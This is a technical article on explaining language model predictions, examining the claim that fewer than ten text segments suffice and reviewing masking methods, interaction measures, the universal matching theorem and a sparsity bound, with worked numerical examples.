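# How many text segments are needed to explain a language model's prediction faithfully

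## The claim that a few text segments explain a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and models differ in how they split words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Elements", which is two tokens in Llama-2-7B ("Element" and "s") but one in Qwen3-8B. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

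To explain a prediction, researchers usually pick one of these steps. They choose a target token, often the one with the highest probability, and ask which parts of the prompt raised or lowered that probability. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", with "beginner" as the target token. "Green hand" is an idiom for a novice that needs both words. Researchers can test the effect of "green" by replacing it with a placeholder that carries no information, running the model again, and measuring how far the probability of "beginner" falls. This is called masking, and nearly everything below depends on it.

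Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, but a few words often seem to have most of the effect on the prediction. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (May 2026) write in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that language models "usually attend to only a small number of salient text segments", and that explanations based on "fewer than 10 salient text segments" are often sufficient to capture faithfully how the model reaches its prediction. A segment here is any piece of the prompt that the analyst treats as one unit, whether a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. A segment is salient if its effect is above some threshold, which they don't specify in that passage.

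The passage comes from an appendix on computational details, while the paper itself is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an existing model on example prompts with the desired responses. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why SFT sometimes helps large models and sometimes harms them. They tracked interactions, which are joint effects of a set of words on the prediction (as with "green" and "hand"), in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters during this training. They found that SFT removes noise-like interactions in a short early stage and then mostly adds new ones that reflect overfitting.

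Computing interactions among all the words of every prompt repeatedly during training would have been infeasible, so the paper samples a small set of words from each prompt. It uses the remark about ten segments to justify this shortcut, but gives no table, figure or citation for the remark.

Zhang and colleagues study how interactions are distributed, averaged over many prompts, so their shortcut of looking at only a few words per prompt only requires that the average stay stable. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters can give a decent estimate of a national result without revealing how any particular neighbour voted. That ten segments faithfully explain one particular prediction is a much stronger claim, and their results on fine-tuning could hold even if it were false.

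### The score

Probability is an awkward quantity to divide among words, because it can't go below 0 or above 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore explain the log-odds of the target token,

$$v(x) = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token given the prompt $x$. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, 0.99 gives about 4.6, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. Adding 2.2 to the score multiplies the odds by nine, wherever on the scale one starts.

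Shen and colleagues report such effects for OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. One of their prompts is a sentence about force and acceleration that ends "as described by Newton's laws of", and the model continues with "motion". The word "laws" has the largest effect, 5.99, which corresponds to a factor of about 400 in the odds compared with a prompt in which all the analysed words are masked. "Newton's" has an effect of 3.73, the pair "Newton's" and "laws" adds another 1.10 when both are present, and "acceleration" and "force" have effects of less than 1 each. Two words therefore account for most of the listed effect. This is an easy case because the sentence is short and its last words are a stock phrase.

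Zhang and colleagues define their score for a whole response as the sum of the log-odds of its tokens, but their interaction analysis uses only the first token. Ten segments could be enough to explain the first word of an essay but far too few to explain the whole essay. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compares interactions across models, lists the same restriction to one token among its limitations and warns that such explanations may not fully characterise multi-step reasoning or long answers.

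### Faithful and plausible

"Faithfully" has a technical meaning in this claim. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

In one of the errors that Shen and colleagues examine, a plausible explanation would differ from a faithful one. The prompt says that Mike's mum had three kids, two of whom are Luis and Drake, and asks for the name of the third. OPT-1.3B answers "Drake". Asked which words matter, a person would probably point to "Mike's", "3 kids" and "2 of them", which is a plausible account of how one solves the riddle. But the word "Drake" in the prompt has by far the largest effect on the model's answer (6.94), followed by "name" (1.15), so a faithful explanation has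 to include the effect of "Drake".

Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so evaluators use proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem. For their proxy, Zhang and colleagues build a surrogate, a simple function made of interactions, and call it faithful if it reproduces the model's score on every masked version of the prompt. They follow the method of Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* is more cautious, calling such matching a significant advantage but "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

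Before large language models, researchers working on text classifiers were already looking for short explanations. These included short rationales, which are excerpts of the input that could support the prediction on their own, and sparse local explanations, which approximate a network's behavior near one input using only a few terms. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, credits DeYoung and colleagues with two widely adopted tests of such explanations, sufficiency (how much of the score remains when only the chosen segments are kept) and comprehensiveness (how much of the score is lost when they are removed).

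### Three counts

Suppose an analyst picks ten words from a prompt and masks them one at a time. Three of them each change the score by more than 0.5. She then computes the effects of all possible combinations of the ten words and finds forty interactions that are more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. For the same prediction, she could easily report the ten segments analysed, the three that matter, or the forty interactions as "the size of the explanation".

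Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, took ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, giving 1,024 possible interactions per sentence, counting the empty set. On average, about 30 interactions per sentence had more than 5% of the strength of the strongest one in OPT-1.3B and Aquila-7B, and about 50 did in LLaMA-7B, though the number varied widely between sentences. Zhang and colleagues put the usual number at 50 to 150 per input, as do Lou and colleagues. These papers all share a corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so their findings are not fully independent.

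Whatever the exact figure, "fewer than ten" cannot be a count of interactions. It is also a little odd that there are forty interactions but only three important words. Five words have only 31 non-empty subsets, so forty interactions of the AND type (all the words of the set must be present) must involve at least six words. The other words in the analyst's prompt therefore contribute small joint effects, which can partly cancel. Whether she says that these words matter depends on the threshold she chooses.

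Zhang and colleagues conflate the other two counts when they describe an explanation as "based on" fewer than ten salient segments. The wording implies that the segments analysed are also the segments that matter, which is true if they were chosen well. Lou and colleagues chose ten semantically meaningful words at random from each prompt, citing computational efficiency. They set the number at ten themselves, so it can't also count as a finding.

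### What has to be fixed before anyone can count

The number of segments needed to explain a prediction faithfully depends on what counts as a segment, which score is to be explained and how much error is acceptable.

The claim can be nearly empty if the segments are long. Zhang and colleagues use words as segments in their experiments, but they also suggest using phrases or sentences to keep the number of segments down. Explaining a prediction with fewer than ten words from a 300-word prompt is a strong finding, but fewer than ten sentences could make up the entire prompt.

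It also matters which words the explanation could not include. In their work on multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues analyse only the words of the question and the options. They never mask the template ("Answers:", "A.", "B." and so on), so it gets no share of the explanation, even though it can affect the result. In their opening example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template moves the model from the correct option to a wrong one.

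In an invented example, the full prompt has a log-odds score of 4.0, and the prompt with all ten candidate words masked has a score of −1.0. Keeping only the best two words gives 2.8, the best three 3.5, and the best six 3.95. Zhang and colleagues measure error relative to the gap between the full and the fully masked prompt, which is 5.0 here, so two words leave an error of 24%, three leave 10%, and six leave 1%. In probabilities, two words already give 0.94 where the full prompt gives 0.98, which is close enough for many purposes. The same model's prediction can therefore need two, three or six words, depending on which score is used and how much error is allowed.

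The error also depends on which inputs it is measured on. Chen and colleagues give the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing" as an example of redundancy, where either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion. If only "boring" is kept, the prediction stays negative, so one word looks sufficient. But an explanation that lists only "boring" will be wrong about the version of the sentence in which "boring" is masked and "disappointing" is not. Zhang and colleagues require a match on all the masked versions, which is a much stricter test than whether the chosen words suffice by themselves.

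### Why the number matters

Each candidate segment is either kept or masked, so $n$ segments give $2^n$ versions of the prompt, and testing them all takes $2^n$ runs of the model. Ten segments need 1,024 runs, twenty need about a million, and thirty need about a billion. At a hundred runs per second, testing every version for one predicted token takes about ten seconds with ten segments, three hours with twenty, and four months with thirty. Approximate methods can avoid testing every version when few interactions between segments are strong, but exact results become impractical somewhere between twenty and thirty segments on almost any compute budget.

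If fewer than ten segments are enough, the number of runs stays at around a thousand however long the prompt gets, although each run still takes more compute on a longer prompt or a larger model. This would matter most for the models people most want to explain. Lou and colleagues left larger models and closed frontier models out of their experiments, citing computational constraints.

But the saving assumes that we already know which ten segments to take. A 200-word prompt contains more than $10^{16}$ sets of ten words, too many to try. The obvious shortcut is to mask each word once and keep those that change the score most. This method can fail badly on the sentence about the movie. Masking "boring" changes little because "disappointing" is still there, and vice versa, so the method omits both words that decide the prediction.

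## Cutting a prompt into segments and masking them

An analyst must first decide where to cut the prompt and what to put in place of each masked segment. Both decisions can change how many segments seem to matter.

### The unit

Take this invented prompt, with strokes between the phrases:

> My sister Anna moved abroad / to work as a nurse / in a hospital in Lisbon. / She rents a small flat / above a very noisy bakery / and walks to work daily. / Last week her new landlord / sent a letter in Portuguese / that she could not read. / The main language people speak / in the country she chose / is, as everyone there knows,

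A capable model will probably continue with "Portuguese". The prompt has 60 words, 12 phrases and 4 sentences, the last of them unfinished. Ten segments would make up a sixth of the prompt if they were words and most of it if they were phrases, and the prompt has fewer than ten sentences. Coarser segments reduce the number of masked versions from about $10^{18}$ with words to 4,096 with phrases and 16 with sentences, but they give a less detailed explanation. If the third sentence matters, the analyst still doesn't know whether "Portuguese" or the mention of the landlord was responsible.

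Single tokens are the smallest unit, but masking them individually can leave part of a word visible. If a model splits "Lisbon" into "Lis" and "bon", for example, it may be able to predict the masked token from the other one. Lou and colleagues therefore mask all tokens of a word together. Many tokens also carry little meaning. In *XU-RS* (2026), a study of what drives a language model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, only tokens that contain a letter or digit are eligible, which excludes bare punctuation.

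Scoring small pieces and combining the scores can give a different result from masking a large piece. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace statements in long conversations back to earlier turns. They score whole sentences, to reduce noise from punctuation and common tokens, and give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. A turn with thirty sentences therefore has more chances of a high score than a turn with one. Adding up the scores instead would miss most of the combined effect of the two adjectives in the "boring and disappointing" movie example.

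The unit also affects what counts as an interaction. "Green hand" is one segment with one effect if the analyst treats it as a phrase, but two segments with a joint effect if she treats it as two words, so the number of segments changes even though the model is the same.

### Ways to remove a segment

The simplest method is deletion, which needs only an interface that accepts text and reports token probabilities. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves the remaining text intact, but deleting a word often breaks its sentence or changes what it says. Without "Lisbon", the first sentence of the example ends with "in a hospital in". Without "not", the text is natural but says the opposite, that Anna can read the letter, so the change in score reflects both the loss of one statement and the addition of another. Deletion also shifts the positions of all later tokens and can change how the remaining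 text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deleting tokens in its tests for these last two reasons.

A placeholder token keeps the later tokens in their original positions. It requires an interface that accepts special tokens, which usually means an open model. Most models that generate text have no dedicated mask token, so Qin and colleagues use the token for unknown words in Llama-2 and Mistral, a reserved token in Llama-3, and the end-of-text marker in most of their Qwen models. They claim that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", meaning without giving the model input unlike its training data.

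An end-of-text marker may not be a neutral mask. It typically separates unrelated documents in training data, so a model may have learned to disregard what comes before it. The choice of mask also complicates comparisons between models. Within the Qwen3 series, Qin and colleagues use the end-of-text marker for the 4B and 32B models but an image padding token for the 8B and 14B models, so any difference in results between these two groups could partly come from the masks.

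An analyst with access to a model's weights can instead overwrite a word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. Zhang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues use a fixed baseline vector meant to represent no information, while *XU-RS* sets the embedding to zero. Both methods keep the prompt's length intact, but the replacement vector may still carry information, because the model still processes that position and later words can draw on it.

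Blocking attention avoids this. Attention is the step in which a model updates each position with a weighted average of information from the positions up to that point. If position $j$ holds information $u_j$ and has relevance $a_{tj}$ for position $t$, the average with masking is

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}} u_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}}},$$

where $\chi_j$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a masked one. This is the form that Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use. Suppose three words have attention shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the first had never been there. At least one position has to stay unmasked, such as the marker at the start of the text, because otherwise the denominator can be zero.

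Liaw and colleagues show that if the block applies in every layer, the model computes exactly what it would if the token were deleted and all others kept their old positions, so the only remaining distortion is a gap in the position numbers. If the block starts only when the model begins to answer, the words after "Lisbon" have already absorbed information about it and can pass it on. Blocking a token this way requires control over the model's internals, so it can't be done with closed models.

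The same formula allows partial masking, with $\chi_j$ anywhere between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the three shares above become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. This makes the score a smooth function of the weights, so an analyst can use its slopes to estimate the effect of full removal. But a partly masked word has no natural meaning, and Liaw and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to implement partial masking. Some implementations lack the smoothness that their method relies on.

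*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) instead adds random noise to the embeddings of words. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the prediction falls. This method also needs access to the embeddings. It measures how sensitive the model is to a small disturbance of a word, which can differ from the effect of removing the word.

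### How much the choice changes the result

The *Noiser* experiments give some indirect evidence. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rate each method on sufficiency and comprehensiveness combined, using a logarithmic scale where 0 means no better than random scores. Averaged over six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, unscaled noise scored 1.09, while the same kind of noise divided by its expected length scored 1.72. The gap was wider for Gemma-2-9B, at 1.47 against 2.79. On short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", their preferred noise level averaged 1.81, while occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input, averaged 0.46.

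So the way a method disturbs a word can greatly affect how well its scores do. The implications for counting segments are less clear, because the test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order and so doesn't show how many words would enter or leave a top ten. It also randomly masks parts of the embeddings, which may favour a method that disturbs embeddings too.

Distortion can also depend on a word's position. *AttenMIA* (2026), which uses attention patterns to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, masked tokens one at a time and measured how the attention pattern changed. Masking the earliest tokens caused large shifts, while masking later ones caused smaller shifts in varied directions. The paper measured attention, not the prediction, but its result is a reason to be suspicious if a word like "My" at the start of the example prompt comes out as important.

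Qin and colleagues show that small formatting changes can alter the finer parts of an explanation. They kept the masks and candidate words the same and changed only letter case and separators in the surrounding template. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Using a different mask token can presumably also change the interactions this much.

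Their results on the choice of unit are more reassuring. They repeated their analysis of open-ended tasks with related words merged into phrases and reached the same conclusions about which models are less sensitive to the wording of prompts. But these conclusions are about averages over many prompts, so the important segments of any one prompt could still change with the unit.

### The objection that masked text is unnatural

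A photograph usually remains recognisable when a patch is blacked out, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues point out that even a small change to text can produce input unlike anything in training and destabilise the prediction. The score then falls both because the word's meaning is lost and because the model has trouble with the strange input, but an explanation should include only the effect of the lost meaning.

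The problem is worse for methods that use every masked version of the prompt. With ten candidate words, at least five are missing in 638 of the 1,024 versions, so a surrogate that matches the model on all of them is mostly matching it on text that nobody would type. This matters more for short prompts, because masking ten words of a twelve-word sentence leaves only two, whereas masking ten words out of 300 may do little harm.

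One can try to subtract the damage that masking itself causes. *XU-RS* masks the highest-ranked token, measures the change in the model's uncertainty, and compares it with the average change from masking 20 randomly drawn eligible tokens. If zeroing any embedding disrupts the model by about the same amount, that amount cancels out. But *XU-RS* acknowledges that the random tokens match the top one only in the number masked and the masking method. If masking some words causes more damage than masking others for reasons unrelated to their meaning, as the results on early tokens suggest, part of that damage will remain.

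Another reply is to train the model on masked text, so that the mask is a normal input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained this way, which has learned an embedding that represents missing text. To score a word, the researchers move in small steps from the mask's embedding to the word's and add up how the output responds. They argue that ordinary models, which learn only to predict the next token, have no such baseline and never learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information. This contradicts Qin and colleagues' claim about their placeholders, and it is more convincing, at least for tokens that had no such role in training. The trained mask is probably the cleanest answer to the objection, but it doesn't help explain an existing model, because training that model further on masked text would change the model being explained.

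Replacing a segment with other plausible text keeps the input natural, but the segment's measured effect then depends on which alternatives the analyst draws and how often. For example, replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" should leave the answer as "Portuguese", while replacing it with "Madrid" makes the two clues in the prompt conflict. Some tests of sufficiency require the same choice of alternatives.

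Removing a segment may also have little effect even if the model uses it when it is there, because the model may fill the gap. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cut pieces out of written chains of reasoning and had models answer again. Cutting a piece from the middle, such as a tenth of the tokens, changed the answers less than cutting the beginning or the end. The paper suggests that models may infer the missing steps.

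The objection hardly matters for some purposes. Someone who wants to know what a model would have answered without a certain document can delete it, and the shorter prompt is still an ordinary one. But sentences and documents, the units that are easiest to remove cleanly, are also the ones for which "fewer than ten" is least informative.

### Scoring a whole answer

Most answers have more than one token. For an answer of $m$ tokens, Zhang and colleagues' summed score is

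$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th answer token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The answer stays fixed: the analyst records what the model wrote for the full prompt and then measures how likely each masked prompt makes those same tokens. Liaw and colleagues do the same with $\log p_i$, whose sum is simply the log-probability of the whole answer.

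These two sums can rank segments differently. Raising a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. In log-probability, the same two changes add 0.009 and 0.6. A sum of log-odds therefore gives a lot of weight to tokens that were already almost certain, such as the second half of a word whose first half is already in the text.

Either sum hides which part of the answer a segment affects, as a test case from Liaw and colleagues shows. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. The model answered in a full sentence, saying that the coating turns blue when it is heated above 400 degrees. Deleting the item about the coating lowered the score far more than deleting any other, as one would hope. But only "blue" answers the question. The answer also repeats the name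 of the coating's maker, which was already in the question, and gives a temperature that nobody had asked for. One can't tell from the total alone how much of the item's effect concerns the colour.

Effects on different answer tokens can also cancel. If a segment adds 2 to the score of one token and subtracts 2 from another's, its total effect is zero and it is left out of the explanation, even though it influenced both. And because the wording of the answer is fixed, a masked prompt that would lead the model to reply just "Blue" can get a low score even though the content of the answer is the same.

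The alternative is to explain each token separately. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues do this for ten-token continuations of Wikipedia biographies. They score all the text before each token, including the part of the continuation the model has already written, so some of the credit goes to the answer's earlier words instead of the prompt. The number of segments also becomes harder to state, because if each of ten tokens depends on four segments, the whole answer may depend on anywhere from four to forty.

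## Interactions between segments: definition, exact matching and sparsity

Once an analyst has chosen candidate segments, a way to mask them and a score, she can run the model on every combination of masked and unmasked segments. Ten segments give 1,024 scores, which are far too many to read as an explanation. She can rewrite these scores as sums of interactions, which are effects that each belong to a particular set of segments. She hopes that most interactions are close to zero and that the few large ones explain the prediction.

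### AND interactions

Let $v(T)$ be the score of the prompt that keeps the segments in the set $T$ and masks all other candidates. The AND interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of segments in $S$, also known as the order of the interaction. The sum runs over all subsets of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself.

Take "green" and "hand" as the only candidates, with "beginner" as the target. Suppose the score is −2 with both words masked, −1.5 with only "green", −1.8 with only "hand", and 3 with both. (These numbers are invented.) The effects are

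- "green": −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5
- "hand": −1.8 − (−2) = 0.2
- both: 3 − (−1.5) − (−1.8) + (−2) = 4.3

Adding the three effects to the starting score of −2 gives 3, the score of the full prompt. If the two words had only their separate effects, the full prompt would score −1.3, and the joint effect of 4.3 is the difference between these two scores. Either word alone raises the probability of "beginner" from 0.12 to less than 0.2, while both together raise it to 0.95.

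Interactions in larger sets are calculated the same way. Suppose the sentence also contains "not", and the joint effect of "green" and "hand" is 1.0 when "not" is present and 4.3 when it is masked. The interaction of all three words is then 1.0 − 4.3 = −3.3. In general, when a segment is added to a set, the interaction of the enlarged set is the original set's joint effect with that segment present minus its joint effect with that segment masked. Qin and colleagues asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" was about 0.52 in favour of the correct option, dogs, but it fell to −0.06 when they changed the letter case of the template.

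The economist John Harsanyi introduced the formula in cooperative game theory in 1963. It gives the part of a coalition's payoff that its sub-coalitions don't account for. Ren and colleagues show that the Shapley value, a better-known way to divide a payoff among players, splits each interaction equally among its members. The Shapley value of "green" is therefore 0.5 plus half of 4.3, or 2.65, and that of "hand" is 2.35. They add up to 5.0, the difference in score between the full and the fully masked prompt. Leave-one-out, the drop in score when a single word is masked, gives 4.8 for "green" and 4.5 for "hand". These add up to 9.3 because leave-one-out counts the whole joint effect for each word.

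The formula for $I(S)$ uses only prompts that lack every candidate outside $S$. With ten candidate words, the effect of a pair comes from four prompts, each missing at least eight of the words. Interactions among the fewest candidates therefore depend on the most heavily masked text, where the objection about unnatural inputs is strongest.

### OR interactions

AND interactions describe redundancy badly. In the earlier example of the "boring and disappointing" movie, suppose the score for a negative opinion is 0 with neither adjective and 2 with either one or both. The AND effects are 2 for "boring", 2 for "disappointing" and 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2 for the pair. The adjectives duplicate each other, but the −2 makes it look as if they counteract each other.

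An OR interaction takes effect when at least one segment of the set is present. A single OR effect of 2 for the two adjectives reproduces all four scores. Leave-one-out gives each adjective zero because it sums all the AND effects that include the segment, here 2 and −2.

With $N$ as the set of all candidates, the OR interaction is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T).$$

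This formula starts from the full prompt and masks segments, while the AND formula starts from the fully masked prompt and restores them. Chen and colleagues point out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "unmasked" swapped. In the example, the score falls by 2 only if "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked. An OR effect can also be negative. Lou and colleagues found one of −0.53 between "fly" and "airspace" for the target "rules", so the presence of either word made "rules" less likely.

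The more redundant the segments are, the more AND interactions a single OR interaction can replace. If any one of five synonyms is enough for the full effect, one OR interaction describes this exactly, while AND interactions alone would require 31, all of the same size and with alternating signs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of an image classifier that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. OR interactions are in turn inefficient for idioms. Describing "green hand" with OR interactions alone requires effects of 4.8 for "green", 4.5 for "hand" and −4.3 for the pair. Since a prompt can contain both idioms and repetition, recent papers use both types.

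### Splitting the score

With two types of interaction, the analyst has to decide how much of each score to explain with which type. Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang proposed a method in 2023 that Zhang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both use. It splits the score of every masked state into two parts,

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

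and computes AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. The $\gamma_T$ are free numbers, one per masked state. An optimiser chooses them to minimise the sum of absolute effects,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

Minimising the number of non-zero effects would be ideal, but it is much harder. The standard substitute is to minimise the sum of their absolute values, which tends to push many small effects to exactly zero.

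For the movie sentence, using only AND effects gives a sum of 6, an even split gives 4, and using only OR effects gives 2. No split can give a sum below 2, because the effects must add up to the total change in score, which is 2. For "green hand", using only AND effects gives 5.0, which is the minimum, and using only OR effects gives 13.6.

The best split isn't always unique. In the "green hand" example, an effect of 0.3 for "green", an AND effect of 4.5 for the pair and an OR effect of 0.2 for the pair also reproduce all four scores and sum to 5.0, so the method ranks the two descriptions equally. The difference is harmless here, but with ten words there could be many such ties, and whether some effects near the salience threshold are counted may depend on where the optimiser stops.

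Zhang and colleagues also let the optimiser shift each score by up to 1% of the gap between the scores of the full and fully masked prompts, because small irregularities in the scores can build up in high-order interactions. Ren and colleagues show that if every score contains independent random noise, the variance of the noise in an interaction of order $k$ is $2^k$ times that in a single score. For an interaction between ten segments, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 32, so noise of 0.05 in the scores becomes noise of 1.6 in the interaction. A language model's scores aren't random in this sense, but a model that responds erratically to unnatural masked text could produce the same result.

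### Why an exact match proves little

Papers on interactions usually cite a theorem called universal matching. For AND interactions, it states that for every set $T$ of candidates,

$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I(S).$$

The score of any masked prompt is the score of the fully masked prompt plus the effects of every set whose segments are all unmasked. For example, if only "green" is unmasked, the score is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5.

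The proof is short. By definition $I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$, so the right-hand side is the sum of $I(S)$ over all subsets $S$ of $T$. Insert the definition of $I(S)$ and collect the terms that contain the same score $v(L)$. This score appears once for every set $S$ that contains $L$ and lies within $T$, with the sign $(-1)^{|S|-|L|}$. If $T$ has $k$ more segments than $L$, there are $\binom{k}{m}$ such sets with $m$ more segments than $L$, so the coefficient of $v(L)$ is

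$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k.$$

This is 0 if $k$ is at least 1, and 1 if $k$ is 0, which only happens when $L = T$. Everything cancels except $v(T)$. The same argument works for OR interactions with the roles of masked and unmasked swapped, and adding the two parts of the score gives

$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(S).$$

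This proof does not depend on the language model. Even if the 1,024 scores in the table were random, the interactions would still reproduce them exactly. There are $2^n$ AND effects to match $2^n$ scores, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. OR interactions double the number of effects, which makes an exact match even easier.

Some papers nevertheless treat the theorem as evidence about models. Qin and colleagues infer from it that interactions are "the detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". This doesn't follow, because the theorem would also hold for a model without such patterns. Zhang and colleagues add an empirical check on four combinations of model and dataset and find errors concentrated around zero. But they don't state how many interactions the surrogate used, and if it used all of them, the errors would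 have to be close to zero anyway.

A close match is informative only if it takes few interactions. Shen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on OPT-1.3B, using the 50, 100, 150 and 200 strongest interactions of each sentence. The deviation from the real scores usually shrank as they added interactions, and they judged the match to be good. However, they measured how far the errors spread around their average among masked sentences with similar scores, so the measure would be zero if the surrogate were too high by the same amount for all of these sentences.

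Qin and colleagues report that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduce the scores of all masked states with minimal error. For ten words, that would be about 60 or 100 of the 2,048 effects, used to approximate 1,024 scores. Random scores could not be compressed this way. But even a small percentage of the effects can be too many for a short explanation. The question about egg-laying animals has 13 candidate words and therefore 16,384 possible AND and OR effects, of which 3% is almost 500.

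These tests also check the effects on the same masked states used to compute them. They show that the table of scores has a shorter description, but not whether that description predicts anything new.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues wanted to know when a network must have few salient interactions. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all masked states that keep exactly $m$ segments, in other words the average gain in score from having $m$ segments present. Their theorem needs three conditions:

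1. Limited order: no set of more than $M$ segments has an effect, for some $M$ smaller than $n$.
2. Monotonicity: the average gain $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ increases.
3. Gradual decline: for some constant $p > 0$ and all $m' \le m$, $\bar u^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$.

Gradual decline means that masking segments can't weaken the prediction too quickly. On average, half of the segments must give at least half of the full gain if $p = 1$, and at least 35% of it if $p = 1.5$.

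Under these conditions, the number $R^{(k)}$ of interactions of order $k$ with an absolute effect of at least $\tau$ has the upper bound

$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{\bar u^{(1)}}{\tau\, |\eta^{(k)}|}\, \left| \lambda^{(k)} n^{p+\delta} + \text{lower powers of } n \right|.$$

Here $\lambda^{(k)}$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent that depends on the network's scores. The factor $\eta^{(k)}$ measures how much of the effects of order $k$ is left after positive and negative ones cancel:

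$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}.$$

If the only two effects of some order are 3 and −1, for example, $\eta$ is 2/4 = 0.5.

The proof uses the average gains, which depend only on the sum of the effects at each order because averaging over all masked states with $m$ segments weights all sets of the same size equally. Monotonicity and gradual decline keep these averages from growing much faster than $n^p$, which also limits the sums. A limited sum then limits how many effects can be large, provided they don't cancel. For example, suppose the effects of order 3 sum to 5 and $\eta$ is 0.5. Their absolute values then sum to 10, so at most 40 of them can have an absolute value of 0.25 or more.

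But if $\eta$ is 0.01, the same calculation allows 2,000 effects of that size. Ten segments have only 120 sets of order 3, so the bound rules out nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much higher when effects almost cancel, but argue that it stays far below the number of possible interactions unless $\eta$ is exponentially small. That may be true when there are many segments, but with ten, much less cancellation is enough to make the bound useless.

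Later papers tend to drop this qualification. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, giving the number of salient interactions as order $n^\kappa/\tau$, with no term for cancellation. They also write that language models commonly satisfy the three conditions.

The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. In the "green hand" example, one word alone gives an average gain of 0.35 and both together give 5.0, so gradual decline only holds if $p$ is at least 3.8. Yet three effects describe the example completely. Idioms like this one require a large $p$ because almost all of the gain arrives with the last word. In a longer prompt, other words that help on their own can lower the required $p$.

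### Do language models meet the conditions?

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on the three models and 1,000 sentences mentioned earlier, counting only AND interactions.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average salient interactions in these sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
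| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

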